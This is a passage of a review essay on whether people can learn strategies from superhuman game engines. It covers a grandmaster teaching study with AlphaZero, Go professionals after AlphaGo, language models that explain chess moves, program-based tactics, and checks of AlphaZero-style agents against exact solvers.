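Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. They didn't tell the players which puzzles belonged together or describe the concepts to them. According to the preprint, the players worked at home and had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. A two-hour limit allows about ten minutes per puzzle for a set of twelve. The researchers treated AlphaZero's move as the correct answer, but marked a player wrong for choosing it with the wrong reasoning.

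| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Change in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +1 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +11 |

The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, which would fit 7 puzzles out of 16. With 7 out of 15, the gain is 9 percentage points.

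All four players improved, but together they solved only 11 more puzzles, and 5 of those came from the player who had solved none at first. The other three players' total rose from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39. The fourth player solved just one more puzzle than before.

Schut and colleagues also reported results by concept. Players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a printed standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error is too small to be consistent with the counts. If scores fell by at least one puzzle on each of two concepts and the total still rose by 11, the other eight concepts must have gained at least 13 puzzles between them. Dividing those gains as evenly as possible gives the smallest possible standard error, about 0.32, so the average is at most 2.7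 standard errors above zero. This is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker than the printed figure implies. A cruder check also gives some evidence of improvement. If scores on each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5% of the time.

### A concept that was learned and one that was not

One grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 on the concept that includes the bishop's detour to g5. In the first phase, the grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3, as most trained players would, because the move develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero's bishop also ends up on e3, but it goes to g5 first to provoke Black's pawn to h6, which makes a later queen sacrifice possible. The detour's purpose becomes clear only three moves later, when White captures a knight and lets Black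 take the queen. White gets a lasting positional advantage for the lost material, but no immediate checkmate or other quick return.

In another puzzle for this concept, White makes a quiet queen move to d2. The grandmaster explained that the queen keeps a black knight out of e4, protects f4 and is better placed if White later advances a pawn to b4. The grandmaster called that advance "not natural", because the pawn helps to shelter White's own king. These comments show that the grandmaster understood the line, but they came after seeing AlphaZero's solution. The evidence that the concept carried over to new positions is two correct answers. A player who learned nothing and had a 25% chance of solving each puzzle, the group's average before teaching, would solve at least two out of four 26% of the time.

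The preprint discusses two pawn advances associated with a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. The grandmaster found the advance to g4 but missed the one to a4. Pawns cannot move backwards, so such an advance may gain space but can also leave a permanent weakness behind it, and it is hard to judge when the space is worth the weakness. The two moves are also on opposite sides of the board. If they do express one idea, a player has to recognise it in positions that look quite different, and the grandmaster was not told what to look for.

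### What the design can establish

The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether the players improved because they learned the concepts or for other reasons. By the third phase, they had spent hours on puzzles of this type and had seen that the answers were often slow, odd-looking moves. A player who knows this may reject the obvious move without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that such priming may explain part of the gain, but argue that players at this level are harder to prime because they routinely look for unusual ideas. That is plausible, but the first player initially scored 0 out of 12, so a change of approach alone could have raised the score.

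The team had dealt with the same problem in neural network students by training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but it did not train any grandmasters this way.

The puzzles before and after teaching were different, so players could not rely on memory. They were also allocated at random, so the later puzzles were not systematically easier. However, with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, chance can easily produce a hard set followed by an easy one, which would exaggerate the improvement. Overthinking may have reduced the measured improvement by leading players away from good moves.

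AlphaZero's choice is also a questionable standard. A position can have several moves that lead to the same result with best play, and a player who chooses a different one of these than AlphaZero has made no mistake. One grandmaster raised an objection of this kind about a position involving the advance to g4 and a possible draw. The scores therefore measure how often the players came to agree with AlphaZero. Testing whether they also came to play better would require a judge other than AlphaZero.

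Schut and colleagues give practical reasons for most of these choices. They expected only players at the frontier of chess knowledge to be able to learn concepts beyond it, and few such players exist. They used few puzzles because each takes a long time to analyze. They could not tell in advance which concepts people would be able to learn, so they gave each grandmaster a different set to try more of them. As a result, a large gain may be due to a quick learner or to an easy concept, and the data are not enough to tell which. They taught by example because chess players already train with themed puzzles, and because a generated description might have been wrong. In their abstract, they call the study preliminary and a proof of concept.

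Privacy rules prevent the team from publishing the players' individual answers, but the supporting material contains every prototype used in the experiment. Other researchers could therefore repeat the experiment with more players and a control group.

### Move 37

Go offers evidence on a much larger scale, because professional players have studied with superhuman programs for years and have left records of their games. The best-known example of a strategy that passed from a program to people is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver of the AlphaGo team recalls that players learned to use this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played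 it on the fifth. A stone that high leaves the opponent more territory along the side in exchange for influence over the centre, which players had long considered a bad trade. Some observers thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Silver says that the move has since become part of Go knowledge, and that professionals have also adopted corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero developed in self-play. Players learned these ideas by seeing the moves and working out for themselves when to use them, without anyone extracting the ideas from a network's activations.

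### Professional Go after AlphaGo

The review *Computers and chess masters* describes work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of professionals' decisions was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free engine based on deep learning appeared. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in under two years it levelled off about two percentage points higher. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

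A rise that coincided with the new engines could have other causes, so a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues, described in the same review, is more informative. Players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the engines, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Military service may also limit practice and competition, but the comparison rules out causes that affected all Korean players equally.

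In a further study, from 2023, Shin and colleagues found that decisions had become both better and more novel, and that quality and novelty were positively associated. *Computers and chess masters* takes this as a sign that the engines helped players devise strategies nobody had explored. But the association would also appear if players copied engine moves that no human had played before, since those decisions would be both novel and of high quality.

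Other findings suggest copying. When researchers replayed 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, the human moves matched the program's increasingly often over time, with a steep increase after 2017. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* hypothesizes that people copy solutions from the engines and pass them on. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* analyzes more than 118,000 professional games, 31,559 of them from 2016 to 2024, and finds faster change in openings and a recent decline in their diversity. Novelty can rise while diversity falls if players all adopt the same new moves.

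### Do professionals play more complex games?

Openings are the easiest part of the game to memorise. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026, including the middle game, where memory helps less. It measures "strategic tension", the extent to which unsettled areas of the board depend on one another.

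Their method treats the board as a network. Its nodes are groups of connected stones and contested empty zones, and the strength of the link between nodes $i$ and $j$ is

$$w(i,j)=e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\;\left|\overline{\Delta_i\Delta_j}\right|\;\frac{\sqrt{E_iE_j}}{N}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in KataGo's prediction of who will own area $i$ after a stone is added at a random empty point. The bar denotes the average of the product over many such stones, so the link is strong if the prospects of the two areas tend to change together. The first factor weakens the link as the distance $d_{ij}$ grows, on a scale $L_0$ that shrinks as the board fills. The factors $E_i$ and $E_j$ depend on the size of a zone or on the number of empty points next to a group, and $N=19$ is the width of the board. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these links. If every link has strength 1, tension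 is 1 for two linked areas, 1.41 for three areas in a chain, and 2 for three areas that are all linked to one another.

Tension in professional games rose over the period, with an $R^2$ of 0.643 and a $p$-value of 0.002. If these figures come from an ordinary straight-line fit, they imply only about a dozen data points, presumably multi-year averages. The timing also doesn't fully fit the paper's title. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to climb after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a raised level. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early rise with the first programs based on Monte Carlo tree search, but those programs were still much weaker than professionals, so professionals had little reason to learn from them. Something else probably contributed to the increase before AlphaGo.

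The analysis does provide evidence against the simplest kind of copying. In tournaments between different engines, the engines played further from the previous move than professionals do, closer to the edge, and less often in contact with enemy stones. Since 2016, professionals have shifted slightly in the opposite direction on all three measures. Cerioli and colleagues also generated games that reproduced each group's move statistics without any planning. The version based on the engines had lower tension than the others, so the engines' high tension comes from how their moves work together rather than where they tend to play.

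Higher tension does not by itself mean better play. Among human players it falls as rank rises, because beginners start fights they cannot settle, and random moves produce more of it than most engines do. Professionals' error rates in balanced positions climb steadily through the late middle game, while those of the tournament engines stay low. Professionals' willingness to enter complicated positions seems to have grown more than their ability to handle them as engines do. The measure relies on KataGo's predictions, so the comparison partly depends on one engine, although a check with another engine, Leela Zero, supported it.

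### Tests that would show understanding

Players can copy an engine's move in positions where the engine has shown it, but they need to understand the move to use the idea in new positions and tell when it would fail. Existing Go records could help to distinguish understanding from memorisation, because when an opponent departs from a sequence that engines recommend, the player has to continue without an engine move to copy. After such a departure, the quality of players' moves should fall back towards its level before 2017 if they had only memorised sequences, whereas much of the gain should remain if they had understood the ideas.

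For the chess concepts, a fair test would randomly divide players into two groups, teach each group a different concept, and then test everyone on both. Let $s_{AB}$ be the share of puzzles for concept $B$ solved by players who were taught concept $A$, and so on. The learning specific to a concept is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{AA}-s_{BA})+(s_{BB}-s_{AB})\big]$$

Suppose that players solve 25% of puzzles before any teaching. Suppose also that either lesson adds 15 percentage points by making them look for strange moves, and that learning the right concept adds another 10. Players then solve 50% of the puzzles for the concept they were taught and 40% for the other. The formula gives 10 points, while comparing scores before and after teaching, as in the grandmaster study, would give 25.

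Such a test needs many more answers than the 103 in the grandmaster study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 40% at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 380 answers on matching puzzles and another 380 on the others, or more if answers by the same player tend to be similar. World champions cannot provide that many. Strong players below that level could, but if Schut and colleagues are right about who can learn these concepts, a failure to teach those players would be only weak evidence of what champions can learn.

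The puzzles should also include positions where the concept appears to apply but does not. In the bishop's detour example, researchers could change one detail so that the queen sacrifice loses even after Black's pawn has moved to h6. A player who has only learned to expect surprising moves would still sacrifice the queen, while one who understands the idea would keep her and could name Black's refutation. Asking for the opponent's best reply before revealing any answer would make guessing harder, and repeating the test months later would show whether the knowledge lasts.

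More interactive teaching might also help. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, so that they can see why a natural alternative fails. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) imagine a version of AlphaZero, built on a language model, that works out what a player already knows and designs puzzles just beyond it. They warn that this makes evaluation harder, because each student's responses shape the lesson and no two students receive the same one. Researchers could still compare what students had learned by testing them all on the same set of unseen puzzles.

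## Can the strategies be stated in words or programs?

Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters by example, partly because a generated description of a concept might have been wrong. Chess engines don't explain their moves. A language model can write fluent reasons for any move, even a bad one, but those reasons may be unrelated to why the move was chosen. When a language model explains search statistics, it can at least copy from a record of the search. There is no such record for an explanation in terms of chess ideas, so researchers have to check it in other ways.

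### A language model that reads a chess network

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a system that joins a chess network to a language model. The chess network is BT5, a Leela network with 240 million parameters. The language model is SmolLM3, a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters and almost no chess training. Sixteen connecting layers let the language model use BT5's activations as it writes, and bring the total to about 4 billion parameters. For each position, QUEEN writes an analysis, then recommends a move and gives a principal variation.

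The language model first had to learn to read the activations. Bhaskar and colleagues froze both networks and trained the connecting layers, along with new word-like tokens for squares and pieces, on questions that a program can answer from the rules. The questions came in four stages:

1. The current board, for example which pieces stand on the g-file.
2. The moves available on it, for example which pieces can give check.
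3. The board after one to eight further moves.
4. The moves available on that later board.

Accuracy on new questions was 99.97% for both kinds of question about the board, 99.0% for current moves and 96.1% for later ones. After the next step of training, the full system had an estimated rating of 1,782. A version that skipped this stage and a version that received the board as text instead of through BT5 were both rated 514, the same as a model that lost all its games.

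### Merging the analyses of candidate moves

The researchers trained the model on about 8,400 examples written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to teach it the format of an explanation. They then ran seven rounds of a procedure modelled on AlphaZero's training, with text in place of search results. In this procedure, a mistake is a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points according to Stockfish.

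1. The model analyses a position and proposes three promising moves. If all three are poor, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst of them.
2. The model separately analyses the position after each move.
3. If one of these analyses recommends a mistake, the procedure restarts from that position, up to five times.
4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three analyses into one for the original position, with instructions to add nothing of its own.
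5. The researchers compare the merged line of play with the model's original line at the first move where they differ. They discard the merged analysis if its move is worse, and train the model on the rest.

The merging step has to follow a rule that resembles Richard Bellman's value update from 1957:

$$V(s)=\max_a\,\big[-V(s_a)\big]$$

Here $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, and the minus sign is there because the model evaluates that position from the opponent's side. If the three positions are worth −2.25, 1.03 and 2.68 pawns to the opponent, the first is worth 2.25 pawns to the player, so the merged analysis must recommend the move that leads there. The analyses of the other two positions give the reasons for rejecting the other moves.

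QUEEN's rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697 over the seven rounds, with a dip from 2,539 to 2,434 in the fifth. Each rating comes from 32 games against eight engines. If draws are ignored, the final rating has a standard error of about 80 points, so the dip could be chance, but the overall rise is too large for that. On the same scale, GPT-5.6 Sol rated 2,071, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 2,201 and the median grandmaster 2,730. QUEEN still plays worse than the Leela network it reads from, which Bhaskar and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words.

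### Strong moves with unreliable reasons

A high rating shows that QUEEN recommends good moves, but its reasons could still be unsound. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore used Stockfish to check its lines of play on 1,000 tactical puzzles and had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the text from 1 to 5.

| Measure | QUEEN | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move is not a mistake | 91.6% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
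| Whole line contains no mistake | 68.8% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Soundness of the variations discussed | 3.51 | 3.55 | 3.51 |
| Correct use of chess concepts | 2.76 | 3.30 | 3.61 |
| Fluency | 4.45 | 4.98 | 4.99 |

QUEEN's clear lead on the first move almost disappears over the whole line. When its first move is sound, the rest of the line has no mistakes 75% of the time, compared with 81% for Gemini. This may be partly because QUEEN also finds the first move in harder puzzles.

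QUEEN's weakest score is for chess concepts. Under the grading instructions, a 2 means the analysis contains mostly false concepts, and a 3 means it is generally correct but has serious conceptual errors. One printed example describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that such errors can survive the merging step. The training filters compare moves with Stockfish's, so they would not catch a false claim about a knight. The grades are also weak evidence, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the first training examples and graded its own analyses alongside QUEEN's. The evaluation included no human ratings.

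QUEEN explains its own recommendation, not Leela's. On 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, it recommended a different move from Leela's 53.8% of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that QUEEN does not just copy Leela's move and add reasons afterwards. But QUEEN could still choose its own move first and then add reasons for it. Because it writes its analysis before its final recommendation, researchers could test for this by editing the analysis and checking whether the recommendation changes.

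### Do the ideas hold in other continuations?

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, also from October 2026, tests the concepts in an explanation directly. It asks what becomes true after an engine's preferred move but not after a weaker one. The answer has to be a motif, a short Python function that returns True or False for any board. The test uses 100 positions from master games and three groups of later positions generated with Stockfish:

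- Positives follow the best move and keep its advantage.
- Negatives follow the weaker move.
- Nearby negatives also follow the best move, but the player later gives the advantage away.

A language model sees four positives and four negatives and proposes motifs. The researchers then run each motif on eight unseen positions from each group and compute its generalisation score:

$$G(f)=\min\,(a_{+},\,a_{-},\,a_{\text{near}})$$

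Each of the three terms is the share of correct answers in one group, where the correct answer is True for positives and False for both kinds of negative.

In one test position, the best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the alternative is a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true after the first and false after the second, so it fits the examples. But the pawn can still be on d6 after the player has lost the advantage. If the motif is right on every positive and negative but true on all eight nearby negatives, its score is $\min(1,1,0)=0$. For another position, GPT-5.5 proposed the motif that an advanced white bishop attacks a square next to Black's king, which scored 87.5% and so was right on at least seven of the eight positions in every group.

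Most motifs that the models proposed directly were of the first kind. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 6.2%. The paper's method, BinProp, instead builds a collection of general motifs in advance. A language model makes 100 proposals, and a program tests each on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions:

$$\Delta(f)=\Pr(f\text{ is true}\mid\text{winning})-\Pr(f\text{ is true}\mid\text{losing})$$

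Being ahead in material, for example, is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so $\Delta$ is 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if its $\Delta$ exceeds one point and it does not largely repeat a better motif. To explain a particular move, BinProp selects motifs that have a high $\Delta$ and fit the eight example positions, and a language model turns them into prose. Checking the fit matters most. Without it, the Qwen3.5 model's score fell from about 18% to under 2%, whereas choosing at random among the motifs that passed the check worked about as well as using BinProp's ranking.

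BinProp raised Fable 5's average to 29.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 20.5%. All eight models improved in chess, Go and shogi, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain in chess could be due to chance. In draughts, seven models improved, but Fable 5 fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

These gains are large, but the chess scores are still low. A function that returned True or False at random would average about 35%, because the lowest of three random results averages 2.8 correct out of eight. Real motifs can do worse because they tend to return the same answer on similar boards, and a motif that gets one whole group wrong scores zero. An average of 29.6% therefore does not show that a typical BinProp motif detects when an advantage has been lost.

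Two other results suggest that the score measures something useful. The researchers built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs, giving each motif a fixed weight. Evaluators whose sets had higher generalisation scores agreed with Stockfish more often about which of two continuations was better, with a correlation of 0.66. Fifteen titled players also compared explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so this preference could be due to chance.

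The paper states that its score does not test whether the motifs reproduce the engine's internal reasoning. A motif can predict an advantage that the engine computes in some other way. BinProp is limited to ideas that a language model proposes, so it may miss strategies that players have never described. It does find some unusual motifs, such as one that counts only the material between c3 and f6.

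### Does an explanation match the model's own choice?

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, studied language models that explain their own chess moves. In the main experiment, published in September 2026, the older model GPT-4.1-mini chose and explained moves in 200 endgame puzzles. Only about 8% of its moves matched the puzzle's solution. Parfenova removed the move notation from the explanations and asked a second model, the decoder, to infer the move from the board and the remaining text. If an explanation contains the reasons for the move, the decoder should be able to infer the move from it.

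When GPT-4.1-mini was also the decoder, it recovered its own move in 38–40% of cases and the correct move in only 6–9%. But the same model given the same board may choose the same move regardless of the text. Parfenova used two other decoders on 50 puzzles to measure the effect of the text itself. The figures below show how often each decoder recovered GPT-4.1-mini's move.

| What the decoder received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
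|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Board and explanation without move notation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Nearly all the information the decoders recovered came from the move notation. The small gains from the rest of the text could be due to chance. However, in trials without notation, both decoders failed to return a readable move more than half the time. These failures counted as errors, so the explanations may contain more information than the decoders recovered.

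Irrelevant explanations can also lower accuracy. When Qwen2.5-32B ranked all legal moves from the board alone, it put the correct move in its top three in 42% of puzzles. Adding a brief explanation from another puzzle reduced this to 26%. Chess vocabulary was not a reliable sign of good play either. In rook endings, explanations that mentioned an expected idea made the model's move easier to recover (52%, compared with 40% for the others). However, the move was correct less often (9.2%, compared with 14.3%).

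Recovering a move from the text shows that the text conveys the move, but not that the stated reasons produced it. An invented reason can point clearly to one move, and a true reason, such as an exposed king, may fit several moves. Parfenova therefore treats the test as indirect evidence of faithfulness.

When a language model explains its own move, the same network produces the move and the reasons, and reasons written first can influence the move. But when a language model explains an engine's move, the engine has already chosen it, so only evidence about the engine can show whether the explanation is faithful. For example, if the explanation credits the move to a particular bishop, researchers can remove the bishop and check whether the engine chooses a different move, as Lin and colleagues did with the pawn on g2.

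### Chess tactics as logical rules

A program states a strategy more exactly than prose because anyone can run it and find the positions where it fails. BinProp's motifs are programs, but they only describe boards, whereas a strategy must also choose moves. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) wrote tactics as logical rules that suggest a move whenever a position meets their conditions. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) learned such rules from games. For example, their rule for a fork suggests moving a piece to a square from which it attacks two squares occupied by opposing pieces.

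Both papers went online in October 2026 but describe older work. The first has a 2022 copyright notice from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and the second cites nothing later than 2023.

Krishnan and Martens adapted seven tactics from PAL, a system from 1992 that learned chess patterns from labelled examples, and applied them to 325,830 positions from online games. Coverage, the share of positions where a rule applies, ranged from almost zero for discovered checks to 96% for threats against a piece. They measured the quality of the suggested moves by their divergence from an engine:

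$$D=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\sum_{i}\frac{\big|e(m^{*})-e(m_i)\big|}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

$P$ is the set of positions where the tactic applies, $m_i$ is its $i$-th suggestion, $m^{*}$ is the engine's best move and $e$ is the engine's evaluation. The divergence from Stockfish 14 was 328 for random legal moves and between 339 and 748 for the tactics, so every tactic appeared worse than random play. Five of the seven tactics were closer than random moves were to a Maia network that imitates beginners, and Krishnan and Martens conclude that the tactics produce moves like a beginner's.

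The comparison with random moves may be biased against the tactics. A tactic can suggest up to three moves, and the formula adds up their errors without dividing by the number of moves. Three equally bad moves therefore count 2.13 times as much as one, while the random baseline seems to suggest only one move. Only one of the seven tactics, the skewer (an attack on a king that exposes a piece behind it), had a divergence more than 2.13 times the baseline.

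The rules leave out conditions that a good player would check. For example, the rule for a pin tests whether the pieces are in line but not whether the opponent can capture the pinning piece. Adding such conditions would improve the moves the rule suggests but make the rule longer and harder to read.

Krishnan and colleagues used inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that cover as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible. Their positive examples came from 1,297 moves by beginners. On 100 other moves, the learned rules came closer to the beginners' play than random moves did. In principle, the same method could extract rules from an engine's games, but they did not test this.

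### Imitating a trained agent with a program

Policy distillation trains a simpler model to reproduce the choices of a trained agent. In *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023) used readable programs as the simpler model. They recorded agents in a maze and in small versions of the Atari games Asterix and Space Invaders. Their system then searched for programs, such as "if there is a wall at this position, turn left; otherwise, go forward", that reproduced every action in a short stretch of play.

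The stretches were three actions long at first and grew longer once the system could imitate at least 10% of them. When the same piece of code appeared in several programs, the system stored it as a reusable function. Eberhardinger and colleagues inspected these functions for concepts the agent might have learned.

A short stretch of actions is weak evidence of such a concept. If an agent goes forward three times along a corridor, the program "always go forward" imitates it perfectly but doesn't show how the agent responds to walls. Each program also covers only its own stretch, and Eberhardinger and colleagues left finding a program for the agent's whole policy to future work.

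Krishnan and colleagues generated complete programs for a robot in Karel, a simple grid world, but they learned them from rewards instead of from a trained agent. On five of six tasks, their method matched or beat an earlier one while trying far fewer programs. However, its best program for cleaning a house earned only 0.23 out of a possible 1.1.

None of these projects distilled a system like AlphaZero. Distillation into a readable program involves a trade-off between accuracy and length:

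$$\min_{\rho}\;\Pr\big[\rho(s)\neq\pi(s)\big]+\lambda\,|\rho|$$

Here $\rho(s)$ is the program's move in position $s$, $\pi(s)$ is the agent's move, $|\rho|$ is the program's length and $\lambda$ sets how much brevity matters. A higher $\lambda$ favours shorter programs that disagree with the agent more often. In chess, disagreement in a few positions can be serious, because one overlooked capture can lose the game.

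BinProp's results suggest that readability does not always lower scores much. Nineteen of Fable 5's 20 motifs combine several ideas, and one of them can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn, a passed pawn or an attack on the king. Most of the motifs from another Anthropic model, Opus 5, express a single idea, yet Opus 5 averaged 29.1%, compared with 29.6% for Fable 5. A rule can also be useful without covering the whole game. If it specifies when it applies, players can use it in those positions and look for exceptions.

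## Can an unfamiliar strategy be checked against exact answers?

Writing a strategy down as a rule or a program does not show that it wins. To prove that, someone must show that the player has a good answer to every reply the opponent could make. In logical notation, the claim is

$$\exists m_1\,\forall r_1\,\exists m_2\,\forall r_2\,\cdots\;\text{the player wins}$$

Here $m_i$ is the player's $i$-th move and $r_i$ is the opponent's reply. The symbol $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". A principal variation contains only one reply at each turn, so it cannot prove the claim even if every move in it is excellent.

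A strategy can succeed far more often against one strong opponent than against every possible defence. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) reports that a hand-built network playing king and rook against a lone king achieved checkmate from 61.79% of positions against one strong defender. An exhaustive check of every possible defence showed that it could force mate from only 8.66%.

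### The size of a proof

A chess position offers about 35 legal moves. Listing every line of ten half-moves, five by each side, would give

$$35^{10}\approx 2.8\times10^{15}$$

lines. A proof needs all 35 of the opponent's moves at each turn but only one of the player's own, which leaves

$$35^{5}\approx 5\times10^{7}$$

A computer can easily check 50 million lines, but the lines prove a win only if each ends in checkmate or in a position with a proven result. If the game is still undecided after ten half-moves, the lines end in estimates. Proving a draw takes two strategies, one for each side, showing that neither side can be forced to lose.

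Checking a strategy exhaustively over a whole game of chess or Go is infeasible. Checking one side's strategy in a chess game of 80 half-moves would require about $35^{40}$, or $6\times10^{61}$, lines. A Go game of 150 half-moves, with 250 moves per turn, would require about $10^{180}$. Different move orders often lead to the same position, which reduces the work, but not by nearly enough.

Some strategies have short proofs because one rule covers many replies, as with the bridge in Hex. Chomp is a more complete example. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it and everything below and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned square in the top-left corner loses. On a square board, the first player wins by choosing the square diagonally next to the poisoned one. This leaves one row and one column of equal length, and the first player then answers each move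 in one with the matching move in the other.

The first player can also win on other rectangles, but the proof does not provide a winning strategy. If taking only the bottom-right square loses, the opponent has a winning reply. The first player could have opened with that move instead, since every move removes the bottom-right square.

### AlphaZero on Connect Four and Chomp

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, used exact solvers for Chomp and Connect Four to measure how often AlphaZero-style agents depart from perfect play. Their Chomp solver gives each position $s$ a Grundy number,

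$$g(s)=\operatorname{mex}\{g(s') : s' \text{ is one move away}\}$$

where mex is the smallest non-negative whole number missing from the set. A position with the number 0 is lost for the side to move. Every move from such a position leads to a non-zero number, and from a non-zero number some move always leads back to 0. A player who always moves to 0 therefore has an answer to every reply.

The team trained three agents for each game and board size, then had them play 60 games against themselves. They also tested the agents on positions reached by random moves. A second set of agents learned with an auxiliary loss $l_a$, which the team added to the usual loss $l$ on policy and value:

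$$l_{\text{total}}=l+\lambda_a\,l_a$$

The extra term, weighted by $\lambda_a$, pulls the network's policy towards the moves the solver marks as optimal. The rest of the training stays the same.

| Game | Training | Games without a miss | Optimal moves in games | Optimal moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With auxiliary loss | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |
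| Chomp, 9×10 | Self-play | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With auxiliary loss | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Self-play | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With auxiliary loss | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

In the printed games on square boards, the agents follow the copying strategy from the first move to the last. One extra column breaks the symmetry, and on both rectangular boards the self-play agents gave up a winning position on the first move of every game. Showing the network the three most recent positions instead of one did not help.

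In Chomp, the solver marks moves only in won positions, so every miss gives away the win. The Connect Four solver ranks fast wins above slow ones, so the Connect Four percentages also treat a move that merely delays a win as a miss. In the printed Connect Four game by a self-play agent, 8 of the 39 moves were misses. Five changed the result that perfect play would have produced, including the opening move, which turned a win into a loss. The other three only slowed a win or hastened a loss.

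With the auxiliary loss, the first miss in Connect Four came after an average of 5.3 correct half-moves instead of 0.9. This method needs an oracle during training, so it cannot be used for unsolved games, but it shows that the same kind of network can learn far more of the perfect strategy than self-play taught it. Kong and colleagues suspect that the training signal from search is too weak, but they did not vary the amount of search or the network's design. Training was also short, at 7,000 games for each Chomp board and 14,000 for Connect Four. The researchers describe the agents as strong but report no matches against other players.

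In Connect Four, self-play agents won from 117 of the 814 positions that the solver scored as lost, because their opponents made mistakes. The share was no lower with the auxiliary loss (150 of 863). AlphaZero's value estimates are trained on final results, so games like these lead it to overrate lost positions.

The 60 perfect games on the 10×11 board are not a proof either. After the winning first move, the opponent has 37 replies that avoid the poisoned square, and each leads to further choices, so 60 games sample only a small part of the tree. In random positions, the same agents missed 6 of 35 wins.

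### Chess and Go endgames

Tablebases give exact answers for chess positions with few pieces. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, use them to find errors, which they define as moves that worsen the result a player can force. The grandmaster study was weaker in this respect because it relied on an engine's evaluation, which is not enough to identify such an error.

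A move can also keep a win but delay it. If $d(s)$ is the number of half-moves to checkmate with best play by both sides, and $s_m$ is the position after a winning move $m$, the delay is

$$d(s_m)+1-d(s)$$

If mate was 15 half-moves away and is 18 away after the move, the delay is 4, because the best move would have left 14. An engine could delay at every turn, never make a result-changing error and still fail to win, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A proof that a strategy wins therefore has to show that it makes progress toward mate as well as avoiding result-changing errors. When the tablebase's distance to mate replaced the king-and-rook network's hand-made scoring, the network forced mate from every position in at most 16 moves.

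Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on every position in nine endgames with three or four pieces, except positions where all moves lead to the same result. Haque (2021) also tested it on a sample of positions from a five-piece endgame (king, queen and rook against king and queen). Leela chose one move in each position, and a move counted as a mistake only if it changed the result. The table gives mistakes per million positions for a strong network.

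| Pieces | No search | 400 simulations | 800 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
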